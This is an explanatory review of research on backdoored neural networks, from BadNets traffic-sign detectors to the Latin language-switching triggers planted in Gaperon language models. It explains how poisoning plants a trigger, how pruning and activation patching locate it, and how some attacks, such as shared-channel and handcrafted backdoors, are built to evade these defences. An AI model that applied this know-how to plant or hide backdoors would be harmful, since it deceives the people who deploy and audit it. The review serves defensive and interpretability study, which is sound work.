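# How backdoored neural networks detect a trigger and act on it

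## What a backdoor is and how researchers look inside one

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a slight warp of a whole image, a rare word or a phrase. It makes the network give the target output, which is the class or behaviour that the attacker chose in advance. On other inputs, the network performs about as well as a normally trained one, and it passes ordinary testing because the testers do not know which pattern to try.

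A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the constants in those steps, called weights, and no programmer writes them, so a backdoored network has no line of code that checks for a trigger such as a sticker. To learn how the trigger changes the output, researchers have to study the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

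### A stop sign and a rare phrase

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of American traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign if it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. The detector made this mistake on 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. On unmarked images, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

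Language models can have backdoors too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models (trained them further) on questions about capital cities, some of which included a wrong guess from the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

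Researchers grade a backdoor on two rates. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a set of test inputs:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target ]

Here f is the network, x a test input, y its correct label, and T(x) the same input with the trigger added. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a detector that labeled every sign a speed limit sign would be useless despite having a perfect attack success rate.

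Language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers choose other behaviors to measure. Khilar counts how often the model repeats the user's wrong suggestion when the trigger is present (close to 100% for a working backdoor) and how often it answers correctly when the trigger is absent (about 88%). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a trigger that switches a model from English to German. They also measured how often the model stays in English when the prompt contains a similar but different phrase. A high rate means the backdoor depends on the trigger itself and not on any odd string of words.

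### How training plants the link

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu and colleagues made copies of training images, pasted the yellow square onto the stop signs, changed the labels to "speed limit" and trained the network on the mixture. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels across all the examples. The unmarked stop signs kept their correct labels, so a network that misread every stop sign would have a large loss on them. The square distinguishes the two groups, so weights that make the answer depend on it lower the loss on both. This is the basic reason the network stays accurate on clean images.

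An attacker can plant a backdoor with few training examples. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This procedure does not determine which part of the network will depend on the trigger. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest design would have two networks, one for the ordinary task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that changes the answer when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot build that because the customer specifies the architecture, so one set of weights has to do both jobs. In most research on how backdoors work, the underlying question is whether training then produces something like a small second network inside the first, or something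 quite different.

### The parts of a network

A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, processes a picture in layers. In each layer small filters slide across the output of the layer before, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place. One such map is a channel. Early channels tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to more complex shapes. The last hidden layer before the class scores is the penultimate layer, and the network computes each class's raw score, its logit, as a weighted sum of that layer's activations:

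logit of class c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each logit is a weighted sum of activations, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. A backdoor can therefore determine the output through a single activation, if that activation and its weight towards the target class are large enough to outweigh all the others.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Khilar's trigger becomes four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform only what is already at that position and add the result. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues,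 2026) examines an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, and 4,096 numbers in each residual stream vector.

In a model that writes text, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model predicts the next word from the vector at that position. Many transformers that classify text or images instead put an extra summary token, written [CLS], at the front of the input. The attention heads gather information into this token, and the last layer computes the class from its final vector. Vision transformers get their tokens by cutting the image into small squares.

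A unit is any neuron, channel or attention head that a researcher treats as one removable part. A pathway is the chain of units and connections that carries the trigger's signal from input to output.

### Four tools

The easiest method is to compare activation statistics. The researcher runs the network on clean and triggered inputs, averages each unit's activation over each set, and looks for large gaps. A unit that is inactive on clean inputs and active on triggered ones is a detector. The comparison establishes only a correlation. The unit may help cause the target output, it may respond to an output that other units have already determined, or its activation may not affect later computation. Statistics on weights have the same weakness. Khilar compared suspect models' weights with those of the models they were fine-tuned from, and could name one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary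 backdoors. But resetting all the weights that revealed the trigger left the attack success rate at 97%.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations, for instance to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. If it succeeds, the information can be decoded from that layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful probe shows only this, not that the network computes the property there. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that more complex probes carry a greater risk of inferring features the network never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade-old wave of probing work as a catalogue of information present in activations, and treats what follows from its presence as a separate question.

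A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English and applied them to a model whose trigger switches its output to French. In the later middle layers, the probes classified triggered text as English, even though interfering with the last position in those layers stopped the switch.

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher overwrites a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the backdoor still works. If the attack success rate collapses while clean accuracy holds, the backdoor depended on that unit and the network's accuracy on clean inputs did not. Ablation can overstate or understate a unit's importance. It can overstate it because an activation usually carries several kinds of information, and ablation destroys all of them.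 When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the last trigger position, the language switch stopped, but the model's general abilities also suffered. Ablation can understate a unit's importance when other units compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. They cite one measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, making an important head appear less than a third as important as it was.

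Activation patching is more selective, since it swaps in a realistic activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. The researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then repeats the second run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the kind of question, stays constant, so it can't explain the change in the answer.

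### Measuring how much a patch restores

For a backdoor, the two runs use the same prompt with the trigger intact and with the trigger destroyed. Kulumba and colleagues destroyed it by replacing the trigger tokens' vectors with random noise. They measured the outcome as a logit difference, the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, and defined

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) × 100%

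The vocabulary invites confusion here. "Clean" in this formula means the run with the trigger intact, whereas "clean accuracy" refers to inputs without one.

For example, suppose the logit difference is +6 in the intact run (French well ahead) and −4 in the corrupt run, where the trigger is destroyed. Copying one head's activation from the intact run into the corrupt run raises the difference to −1, so recovery is (−1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 30%. Copying the same head's activation from the corrupt run into the intact run lowers the difference from +6 to +5, a loss of 1 / 10, or 10%. The head can supply a fair part of the signal when the signal is missing elsewhere, but other heads compensate when this head is overwritten.

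Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because a transformer's components add to the residual stream and so contribute roughly linearly to the logits. Adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference too, partly because it also detects components that work against the behaviour.

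The logit difference can also be misleading. A patch that damages the model so badly that all words become equally likely brings the logit difference to 0. In the example above, that would count as 40% recovery even though the patch restored none of the trigger signal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the separate logits as well as their difference.

### Firing, being necessary and being sufficient

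Researchers can find that a unit fires on the trigger, that the backdoor fails without that unit, or that activating the unit alone sets off the backdoor. None of these findings implies another.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) experimentally separated detecting a trigger from acting on it. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a few active directions called features, and tested selected features in three ways. The detection score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed triggers and false alarms lower it.

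| Features tested (8-billion-weight model) | Best detection score | Target language on triggered prompts, before and after removal | Target language on untriggered prompts after adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | no drop | 1% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | at most 1% in layer-by-layer runs |

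All three rows look the same if we measure only detection. The attention feature detects the trigger but does nothing more. The other two rows contain what Antoun and colleagues call causal handles, features that switch the behaviour on or off when changed, but the German ones work in only one direction. This result covers only the features tested, not German in general, since an autoencoder trained on text without triggers yielded a different feature that produced German in 93% of untriggered prompts.

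The wiring between units can produce such splits without any experimental error. Suppose the switch requires two heads, each responding to one word of the trigger. Restoring only one of them in a corrupt run doesn't bring the switch back, but breaking either one in an intact run stops it. If each head can instead detect the whole trigger and cause the switch alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back and breaking one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first arrangement AND and the second OR. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the OR case mathematically in an idealized model: with enough redundant carriers, patching in any one can flip the output, although no single ablation does. Khilar found something similar in a 32-layer model, where the backdoor survived the ablation of any four consecutive layers but not of the first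 eight together.

A unit may contribute to a backdoor even if the backdoor survives when the unit is removed. If patching the unit restores the backdoor, other routes may still exist. Joshi and colleagues add that any such result holds for the prompts and interventions tested.

### Four accounts and six questions

Researchers disagree about what these tools have found. One account is that a few dedicated units detect the trigger and force the target output, as the early *BadNets* work suggested. Another is that the trigger acts through components the model already uses for ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), for instance, reports that some heads that process the Gaperon triggers also process ordinary French and German. A more sceptical account is that backdoors appear localized because the attacks studied were simple and the measurements convenient. Abbasi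 and colleagues list attacks that spread their effects across many layers and filters. The last account is that an attacker who sets the weights directly can build some backdoors that no inspection will find. Khilar summarizes several cryptographic proofs of this.

Six questions put the accounts to the test:

- What keeps the backdoor silent on clean inputs?
- Does the trigger's signal take a separate route to the output, or does it override the ordinary evidence by outweighing it on a shared one?
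- Do a few attention heads carry the backdoor in text models?
- Does the architecture matter, so that vision transformers organize backdoors differently from convolutional networks?
- At what depth does a response specific to the trigger appear?
- Do triggered inputs form a separate group in a layer's activations (latent separability), or do they mix with clean inputs of the target class?

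## The view that a few dedicated units carry the backdoor

The simplest account of a backdoor is that training dedicates a few units to it. These units stay inactive on ordinary inputs, but activate when the trigger appears and push the output towards the target class, while the rest of the network works normally. If so, deleting those units should remove the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups did something close to this in convolutional image classifiers, and their experiments are the best evidence for the account.

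On this view, the units that carry the backdoor are few, and they are dedicated, meaning that the network does not use them on ordinary inputs. Either claim could be true without the other, and some of the experiments provide evidence about only one.

### Neurons that fire only on triggered images

Gu and colleagues looked for backdoor units in two networks. One was a small classifier trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. The backdoor made the network read each triggered digit as the next one, so a 3 became a 4. The first layer had only 16 filters, few enough to inspect by eye, and some of them looked dedicated to the trigger. The backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a normally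 trained network.

A pixel in a fixed, otherwise dark spot is about the easiest trigger to detect. The sticker that triggers the traffic-sign detector appears at many sizes and angles, and the researchers found no first-layer filters dedicated to it. They suspect that the network detects the sticker by combining edges and patches of colour over several layers, as it does for other shapes. In the last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons had high average activations on images with the sticker and none on clean ones. The average activations of all the other neurons were the same with or without the sticker.

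Gu and colleagues also intervened on these neurons and found that they affect the output. They retrained the detector's final layers to recognize Swedish signs and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the sticker. When they repeated this after multiplying the input weights of the three groups of neurons by 20, accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%. Multiplying the weights by 100 lowered it to 30.8%.

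Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4%, which is hard to explain if the neurons were completely inactive on clean images. Some may have been inactive only because a negative bias (the constant a neuron adds to its weighted input) kept the sum just below zero, and larger weights raised it above zero.

### Removing the channels that clean images leave idle

A defender who has never seen the trigger can't look for neurons that respond to it. But if the backdoor's neurons are idle on clean images, the defender can look for idle neurons instead. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this idea with a simple procedure:

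1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the channel with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and check clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, here 4%.

They applied pruning to three backdoored networks. The first recognized faces, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. The second recognized spoken digits, and its trigger was a noise pattern. The third detected traffic signs, and its trigger, a Post-it note, could cause any wrong label. Pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in the face network, from 77% to 13% in the speech network and from 98% to 35% in the traffic-sign network.

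Pruning first removes channels that are inactive on both clean and triggered images, which changes nothing. It then removes channels that only triggered images activate, and the attack success rate collapses while clean accuracy holds. In the three networks, this collapse came when 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone. Further pruning starts to remove channels that the network needs for clean images.

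This figure doesn't show how many channels the backdoor used. Many of the deleted channels had no part in it, because a ranking by clean activation cannot separate an idle channel that detects the trigger from one that does nothing. The experiment is good evidence that the backdoor used dedicated channels, but weak evidence that it used only a few.

Average activation can also miss a small trigger. A sticker covers only a few positions in a channel's activation map, so it can cause a high peak there while barely changing the map's average. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that backdoors shifted the peak much more than measures that sum over the whole map. Pruning by peak activation lowered the attack success rate and kept clean accuracy high.

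*Fine-Pruning* also tests whether backdoor neurons are dedicated by fine-tuning the networks on clean inputs. This changes only the weights that clean inputs use, so it should leave the backdoor intact if its neurons are idle on those inputs. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1% in the traffic-sign network, but from 77% to 43.5% in the speech network and from 100% to 0% in the face network. The face network had clearly visible backdoor neurons, but some of the weights its backdoor needed were presumably also used on clean faces.

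### When the backdoor and the clean task share channels

Liu and colleagues then built networks to defeat their own pruning procedure. They removed a network's idle channels before training the backdoor into it, so that the backdoor had to use the same channels as the clean task. They then put the idle channels back as decoys. In the resulting face network, about 84% of the last layer's channels were idle on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image activated the same remaining channels. In the other two networks, the shared channels made up between 3% and 15% of the layer.

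Pruning now failed. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 4% with the ordinary backdoor and by 55% with this one. The traffic-sign network kept a high attack success rate while its clean accuracy fell.

According to Liu and colleagues, a single channel can serve both purposes in at least two ways. The trigger may suppress channels that clean images activate, or it may drive a shared channel much harder than any clean image does. The networks in these experiments use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so a channel has no maximum output. Suppose a channel reaches 2 on a curved edge and 20 on the trigger. A neuron in the next layer with a threshold of 10 would respond only to the trigger,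 even though clean images often activate the channel too.

So ordinary poisoning tends to produce idle backdoor channels, but a backdoor doesn't need them. The shared backdoors also sat in a small share of the layer, but in those networks that share supplied nearly all of what the layer contributed to classification, so deleting it would make the classifier useless.

Sharing channels has a drawback for the attacker, because fine-tuning on clean images can now change the weights that the backdoor uses. In the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning alone had barely affected the ordinary backdoor, but it cut the shared one's success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%. Fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, reduced the success rates of the face and speech backdoors to 2% or less, whether or not they shared channels. It left the two traffic-sign backdoors at 28.8% and 36.6%. The traffic-sign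 backdoors are harder to suppress because any wrong label counts as a success.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

If a backdoor channel can be active on clean images, inactivity is not a reliable way to find it. Later methods instead measure sensitivity, either how strongly the output responds to a change in a neuron or how strongly a channel responds to a change in the input.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *ABS*, a scanner that decides whether a network has a backdoor. (This Liu is not the first author of *Fine-Pruning*.) ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the medical practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the effect. The scanner gives the network an ordinary image, sets one neuron's activation to each of a range of values in turn, and records the class scores. It marks the neuron as suspect if high values raise the score of one particular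 class, whatever the image shows.

Some harmless neurons pass this test too. A neuron that responds to antlers might raise the score for "deer" on any image if its activation is set high enough. For each suspect neuron, the scanner therefore searches for a possible trigger, an input pattern that activates the neuron. It adds this pattern to images of other classes and reports a backdoor only if the network then consistently assigns them to the suspected class.

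The suspect neuron matters because it guides this search. Liu and colleagues tested an older method, which searches using only the output, on a network that labelled any image containing a yellow rectangle as "airplane". The method found something close to the rectangle in 60% of attempts and something like an airplane's wing in the other 40%.

The tests of ABS covered 177 backdoored and 144 normal networks, with seven architectures and six datasets. With only one sample image per class, ABS detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings and all of them in many. ABS tests whether a unit is sufficient, on the assumption that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target class. The detection rates suggest that this was true of most of the backdoored networks tested. ABS removes no units, so there are no figures for the share removed or for accuracy before and after removal.

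Liu and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for more advanced attacks, and that a search over groups of neurons would be far larger. One neuron may also be sufficient without being necessary, if several others could do the same job. In one family of attacks that the paper describes, the attacker picks neurons in advance and designs the trigger to produce extreme activations in them, so those backdoors have powerful single neurons by design.

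### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to make backdoored networks misclassify images without a trigger. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down more easily than normal ones under the same limit, and they assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class.

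A small calculation shows why this could happen. A backdoor neuron might have a weighted input of 0.5 on a clean image and a bias of −0.6. The sum is −0.1, so ReLU outputs zero. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks in magnitude by 40%, the sum becomes 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, and the neuron fires without a trigger.

Poisoning adds mislabelled images to the target class, and this imbalance alone might make a network lean towards that class. To rule this out, Wu and Wang trained a normal network on a set with the same imbalance, but with extra genuine images in place of the poisoned ones. It was no more fragile than the other normal network.

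Their pruning method looks for neurons whose removal takes this fragility away. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) and solves

min over m of [ α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

Here L is the loss on a small set of clean images, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to them, limited to between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The inner maximum finds the most damaging changes, and the outer minimum adjusts the masks so that even those changes do little harm. The constant α balances the two terms.

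The algorithm alternates between a step that increases the damage and a step that adjusts the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it deletes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. The main experiments used 500 clean images, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

The main test network was ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Across six attacks, pruning lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage points and brought the attack success rate below 1% for five of them. The number of deleted neurons is known for the network in the first row of the following table and for some smaller digit classifiers.

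| Network and trigger | Neurons deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, faint noise over the whole image | 233 of 4,810 (4.8%) | 100% → 0.5% | 94.8% → 93.4% |
| Small convolutional network, corner square | 8 of 560 (1.4%) | 99.99% → 0.3% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Same network, pruning convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 (4.2%) | 99.99% → 0.4% | 99.3% → 99.0% |
| Same network, pruning the fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 (29%) | 99.99% → 4.4% | 99.3% → 92.5% |
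| Network with only fully connected layers, corner square | 560 of 2,000 (28%) | 100% → 1.9% | 98.1% → 93.9% |

The third row is about the strongest evidence for localization. Deleting two channels removed a backdoor that had worked almost every time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The first row is also impressive because its trigger covers the entire image, so the small share can't simply reflect a small patch.

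The last two rows don't fit this view. They involve the same digits and the same corner square, but the method had to delete more than a quarter of the neurons, and clean accuracy fell. Wu and Wang conjecture that the neurons most involved in detecting a simple trigger lie in the early convolutional layers, which would make a later layer a poor place to prune. That may explain the fourth row, but it can't explain the fifth, where the network has no convolutional layers and the method could prune any layer.

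None of the counts is a minimum, because the method also deletes some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor, as Wu and Wang note. The counts aren't a good guide to success either. When Wu and Wang made the search for damaging changes more thorough in the ResNet-18 of the first row, the method deleted 296 neurons instead of 233, yet the attack success rate ended at 31% instead of 0.5%. With so many neurons sensitive at once, the method could no longer pick out the ones that belonged to the backdoor. One would expect this result if particular neurons matter to the backdoor.

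### Channel Lipschitz Pruning

The previous method needs a few clean images, but Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) used no data in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They calculated from the weights how strongly each channel could respond to a change in the input. A trigger is often a small change with a large effect, so they expected the channels that detect it to amplify changes unusually strongly.

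The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. The exact value is hard to compute for a channel deep in a network, but there is a simple upper bound:

amplification of channel k in layer l ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W_1) × σ(W_2) × … × σ(W_(l−1))

The term σ(W_i) is the most that layer i can stretch any vector, and ‖w_k‖ is the same quantity for the channel's own weights. ReLU never increases a difference, so it adds no factor. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so comparing ‖w_k‖ is enough to compare the channels.

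Zheng and colleagues checked the idea on a backdoored ResNet-18 by running the same images with and without the trigger and measuring how much each channel's output changed. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. The pruning rule deletes any channel whose bound is more than u standard deviations above its layer's mean.

For example, in a layer of ten channels, nine with a value of 1.0 and one with 4.0, the mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9. With u = 2, the threshold is 1.3 + 1.8 = 3.1, and the rule deletes the outlier. With u = 3, the threshold is 1.3 + 2.7 = 4.0, and the rule keeps the outlier because its value is not above the threshold. The rule would keep it even at a value of 400, because a larger outlier also raises the mean and standard deviation, and no member of a group of ten can lie more than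 three standard deviations above the mean.

The same arithmetic limits how much the rule can delete in larger layers. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, less than 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above their mean. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10, so they deleted less than 10% of the channels in every layer. They used u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, so they deleted less than 4% of the channels in every layer there.

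Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, these small cuts lowered the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The attacks included a slight warp of the whole image and triggers that differ from one image to the next. The highest remaining attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.9%, for an attack whose trigger differs between images.

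As Zheng and colleagues lowered u, the attack success rate dropped close to zero well before clean accuracy began to fall, so the channels with the highest bounds mattered much more to the backdoor than to the clean task. The gap between the two drops was narrowest for an attack that leaves all training labels correct. Setting u between 3 and 4 worked for most networks, but VGG-16, an older convolutional design, did best at about 9.

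The limit on deletions guarantees that the backdoor didn't disappear merely because the rule removed much of the network. But it also means that the rule can find only a backdoor that stands out in a few channels per layer. If a backdoor moderately raised the values of a quarter of the channels, the mean and standard deviation would rise too, and none of those channels would exceed the threshold at u = 3.

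A failed attempt at pruning is poor evidence that a backdoor is spread across many units. Zheng and colleagues ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning with 1,000 clean images against the warping backdoor on Tiny ImageNet, and it lowered the attack success rate only from 99.9% to 87.0%. Their own pruning rule lowered it to 1.6%, so the backdoor did depend on a small set of channels, which Adversarial Neuron Pruning had missed.

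### How well these methods answer the objection

The two pruning methods can work even when a backdoor's channels are also active on clean images. Such a channel can still have abnormally high amplification, and the min-max search can still find that small changes to it send images to the target class. To that extent, measuring sensitivity addresses the objection that a backdoor can share its channels with the clean task.

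The answer is incomplete, though. Neither paper lists the shared-channel attack from *Fine-Pruning* among the attacks it tested. Wu and Wang also explain the fragility of backdoored networks by assuming that a backdoor neuron is idle on clean images, and the shared-channel attack breaks that assumption. Finding a shared channel also doesn't make it removable. In the min-max formula, the clean-accuracy term pushes the mask of a useful neuron back towards 1, so the method would either keep part of the backdoor or lose accuracy.

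Pruning lowered clean accuracy only slightly in the ordinary backdoors tested, so the network hardly needed the deleted units for the clean task. This supports the view that those units are dedicated to the backdoor, but in a weaker sense than being completely inactive on clean images.

### How few units can be enough

An attacker who edits a finished network can confine the backdoor to a very narrow path. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) and the later *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) replaced a thin slice of a normal network with a small subnetwork that responds strongly to the trigger, which proves that such a path can be enough. Abbasi and colleagues describe a more extreme attack from 2025, ONEFLIP, which implants a backdoor by changing a single bit in a network's stored weights.

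These attacks show what is possible in a network, but they give little evidence about what training on poisoned data usually produces. Direct editing can also serve other purposes. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin set weights by hand to evade many existing defences.

The pruning results are several years old and come from small and medium-sized convolutional classifiers, so it is unclear whether pruning works the same way in vision transformers. Evidence from 2026 on language models is mixed. Khilar's backdoor survived the loss of several layers, whereas the French switch that Antoun and colleagues studied depended on selected features. Such a feature can be spread across thousands of neurons. A backdoor that depends on one is simple to describe and switch off, but there may be no small set of neurons to prune.

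## The view that a backdoor borrows machinery the model already has

A language model that can write French already has components that push its output towards French. An attacker who wants a trigger to switch the model to French therefore only has to train the model to connect the trigger to those components. On this view, a backdoor consists of a new detector for the trigger and a new connection from that detector to existing components, which produce the behaviour.

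If a backdoor borrows components that the model also uses on clean inputs, deleting them should damage ordinary behaviour too. Deleting the dedicated units described in the previous account should reduce clean accuracy only slightly, as it did in many of the image classifiers. Part of the backdoor must be new on either account, since nothing in clean training data would link a particular string of odd words to French.

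### Gaperon and its Latin triggers

Most of the evidence comes from three studies of the same models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English, French and code. They planted the French and German triggers to give safety researchers something realistic to study. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and the German one is three other Latin words.

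The poisoned samples were English passages that switched to French or German after the trigger, often in the middle of a sentence. One breaks off after "large volumes", and the text after the trigger begins "de données" ("of data"). The model trained once on each of 25,600 samples per language. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger was almost as reliable, although German made up less than 1% of the training text.

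### Heads that respond to the trigger and to ordinary French

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, from February 2026, compares the attention heads that carry the trigger's signal with those that carry ordinary information about language. The researchers identified both sets of heads using activation patching.

For the first list, they ran the model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one. They made ten fake triggers per language out of Latin words, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. A model might react to any odd Latin phrase, and the fakes cancel out such a reaction. The researchers averaged each head's output over the real-trigger prompts, copied the average into a fake-trigger run, and measured

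effect of a head = log p(correct French word, with patch) − log p(correct French word, without patch)

The "word" is the first token of the French continuation. Averaging removes what is specific to one passage and keeps what the triggered prompts have in common.

For the second list, the researchers translated 1,000 trigger-free English passages into French and compared runs on each translation with runs on its English original, again measuring the probability of a French continuation. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish. A head with a large effect in these comparisons carries ordinary information about the language of the text.

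They then took the ten heads with the largest effects from each list and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = (heads on both lists) / (heads on at least one list)

If two lists of ten heads have x heads in common, their Jaccard index is x / (20 − x). Five shared heads give 5/15, or 0.33, and identical lists give 1.

In the 8-billion-weight model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The 8-billion-weight model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the expected index is below 0.01. The probability that two such lists would share five heads is less than one in a million.

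Many of the same heads also had the largest effects for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads probably didn't acquire their role from the poisoning. The researchers also compared the most strongly shared head's average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six combinations of model and language, and 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Similarity between the French and German outputs was closer to zero.

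This overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but at every model size, at least four of the top ten trigger heads were missing from the language list. In the 8-billion-weight model, the shared heads lie mostly in the upper third of the network, near the output. Both experiments measured the probability of French text, so late heads that help produce French would appear on both lists regardless of how the model detected the trigger. The result is therefore good evidence that the backdoor borrows existing machinery near the output, but little evidence that it does so to detect the trigger.

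The researchers also tested whether the model needs the shared heads by removing them and comparing its perplexity with that after removing the same number of random heads. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For German, it rose at all three model sizes, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, as the borrowing account predicts. For French, it barely changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models trained on so much French that other heads can compensate. That is plausible, but the test still provides no evidence that the French trigger needs the shared heads in the 8-billion-weight model, where the later studies examine it most closely.

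### The French trigger's route through the network

In May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model layer by layer. The layers are numbered 0 to 31. The trigger is nine tokens long, three for each word, and they put it at the end of an English prompt, so its last token is in the last position. They used noise to destroy the trigger in the corrupt runs and scored each patch by the recovery percentage.

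In the first phase, the model gathers information about the trigger into the last trigger position. Restoring all nine trigger positions brought back almost the full effect from layer 0 onwards, but restoring only the last position at layer 0 did almost nothing. Recovery from the last position rose in later layers along an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 evidently copy information from the other trigger tokens into the last one.

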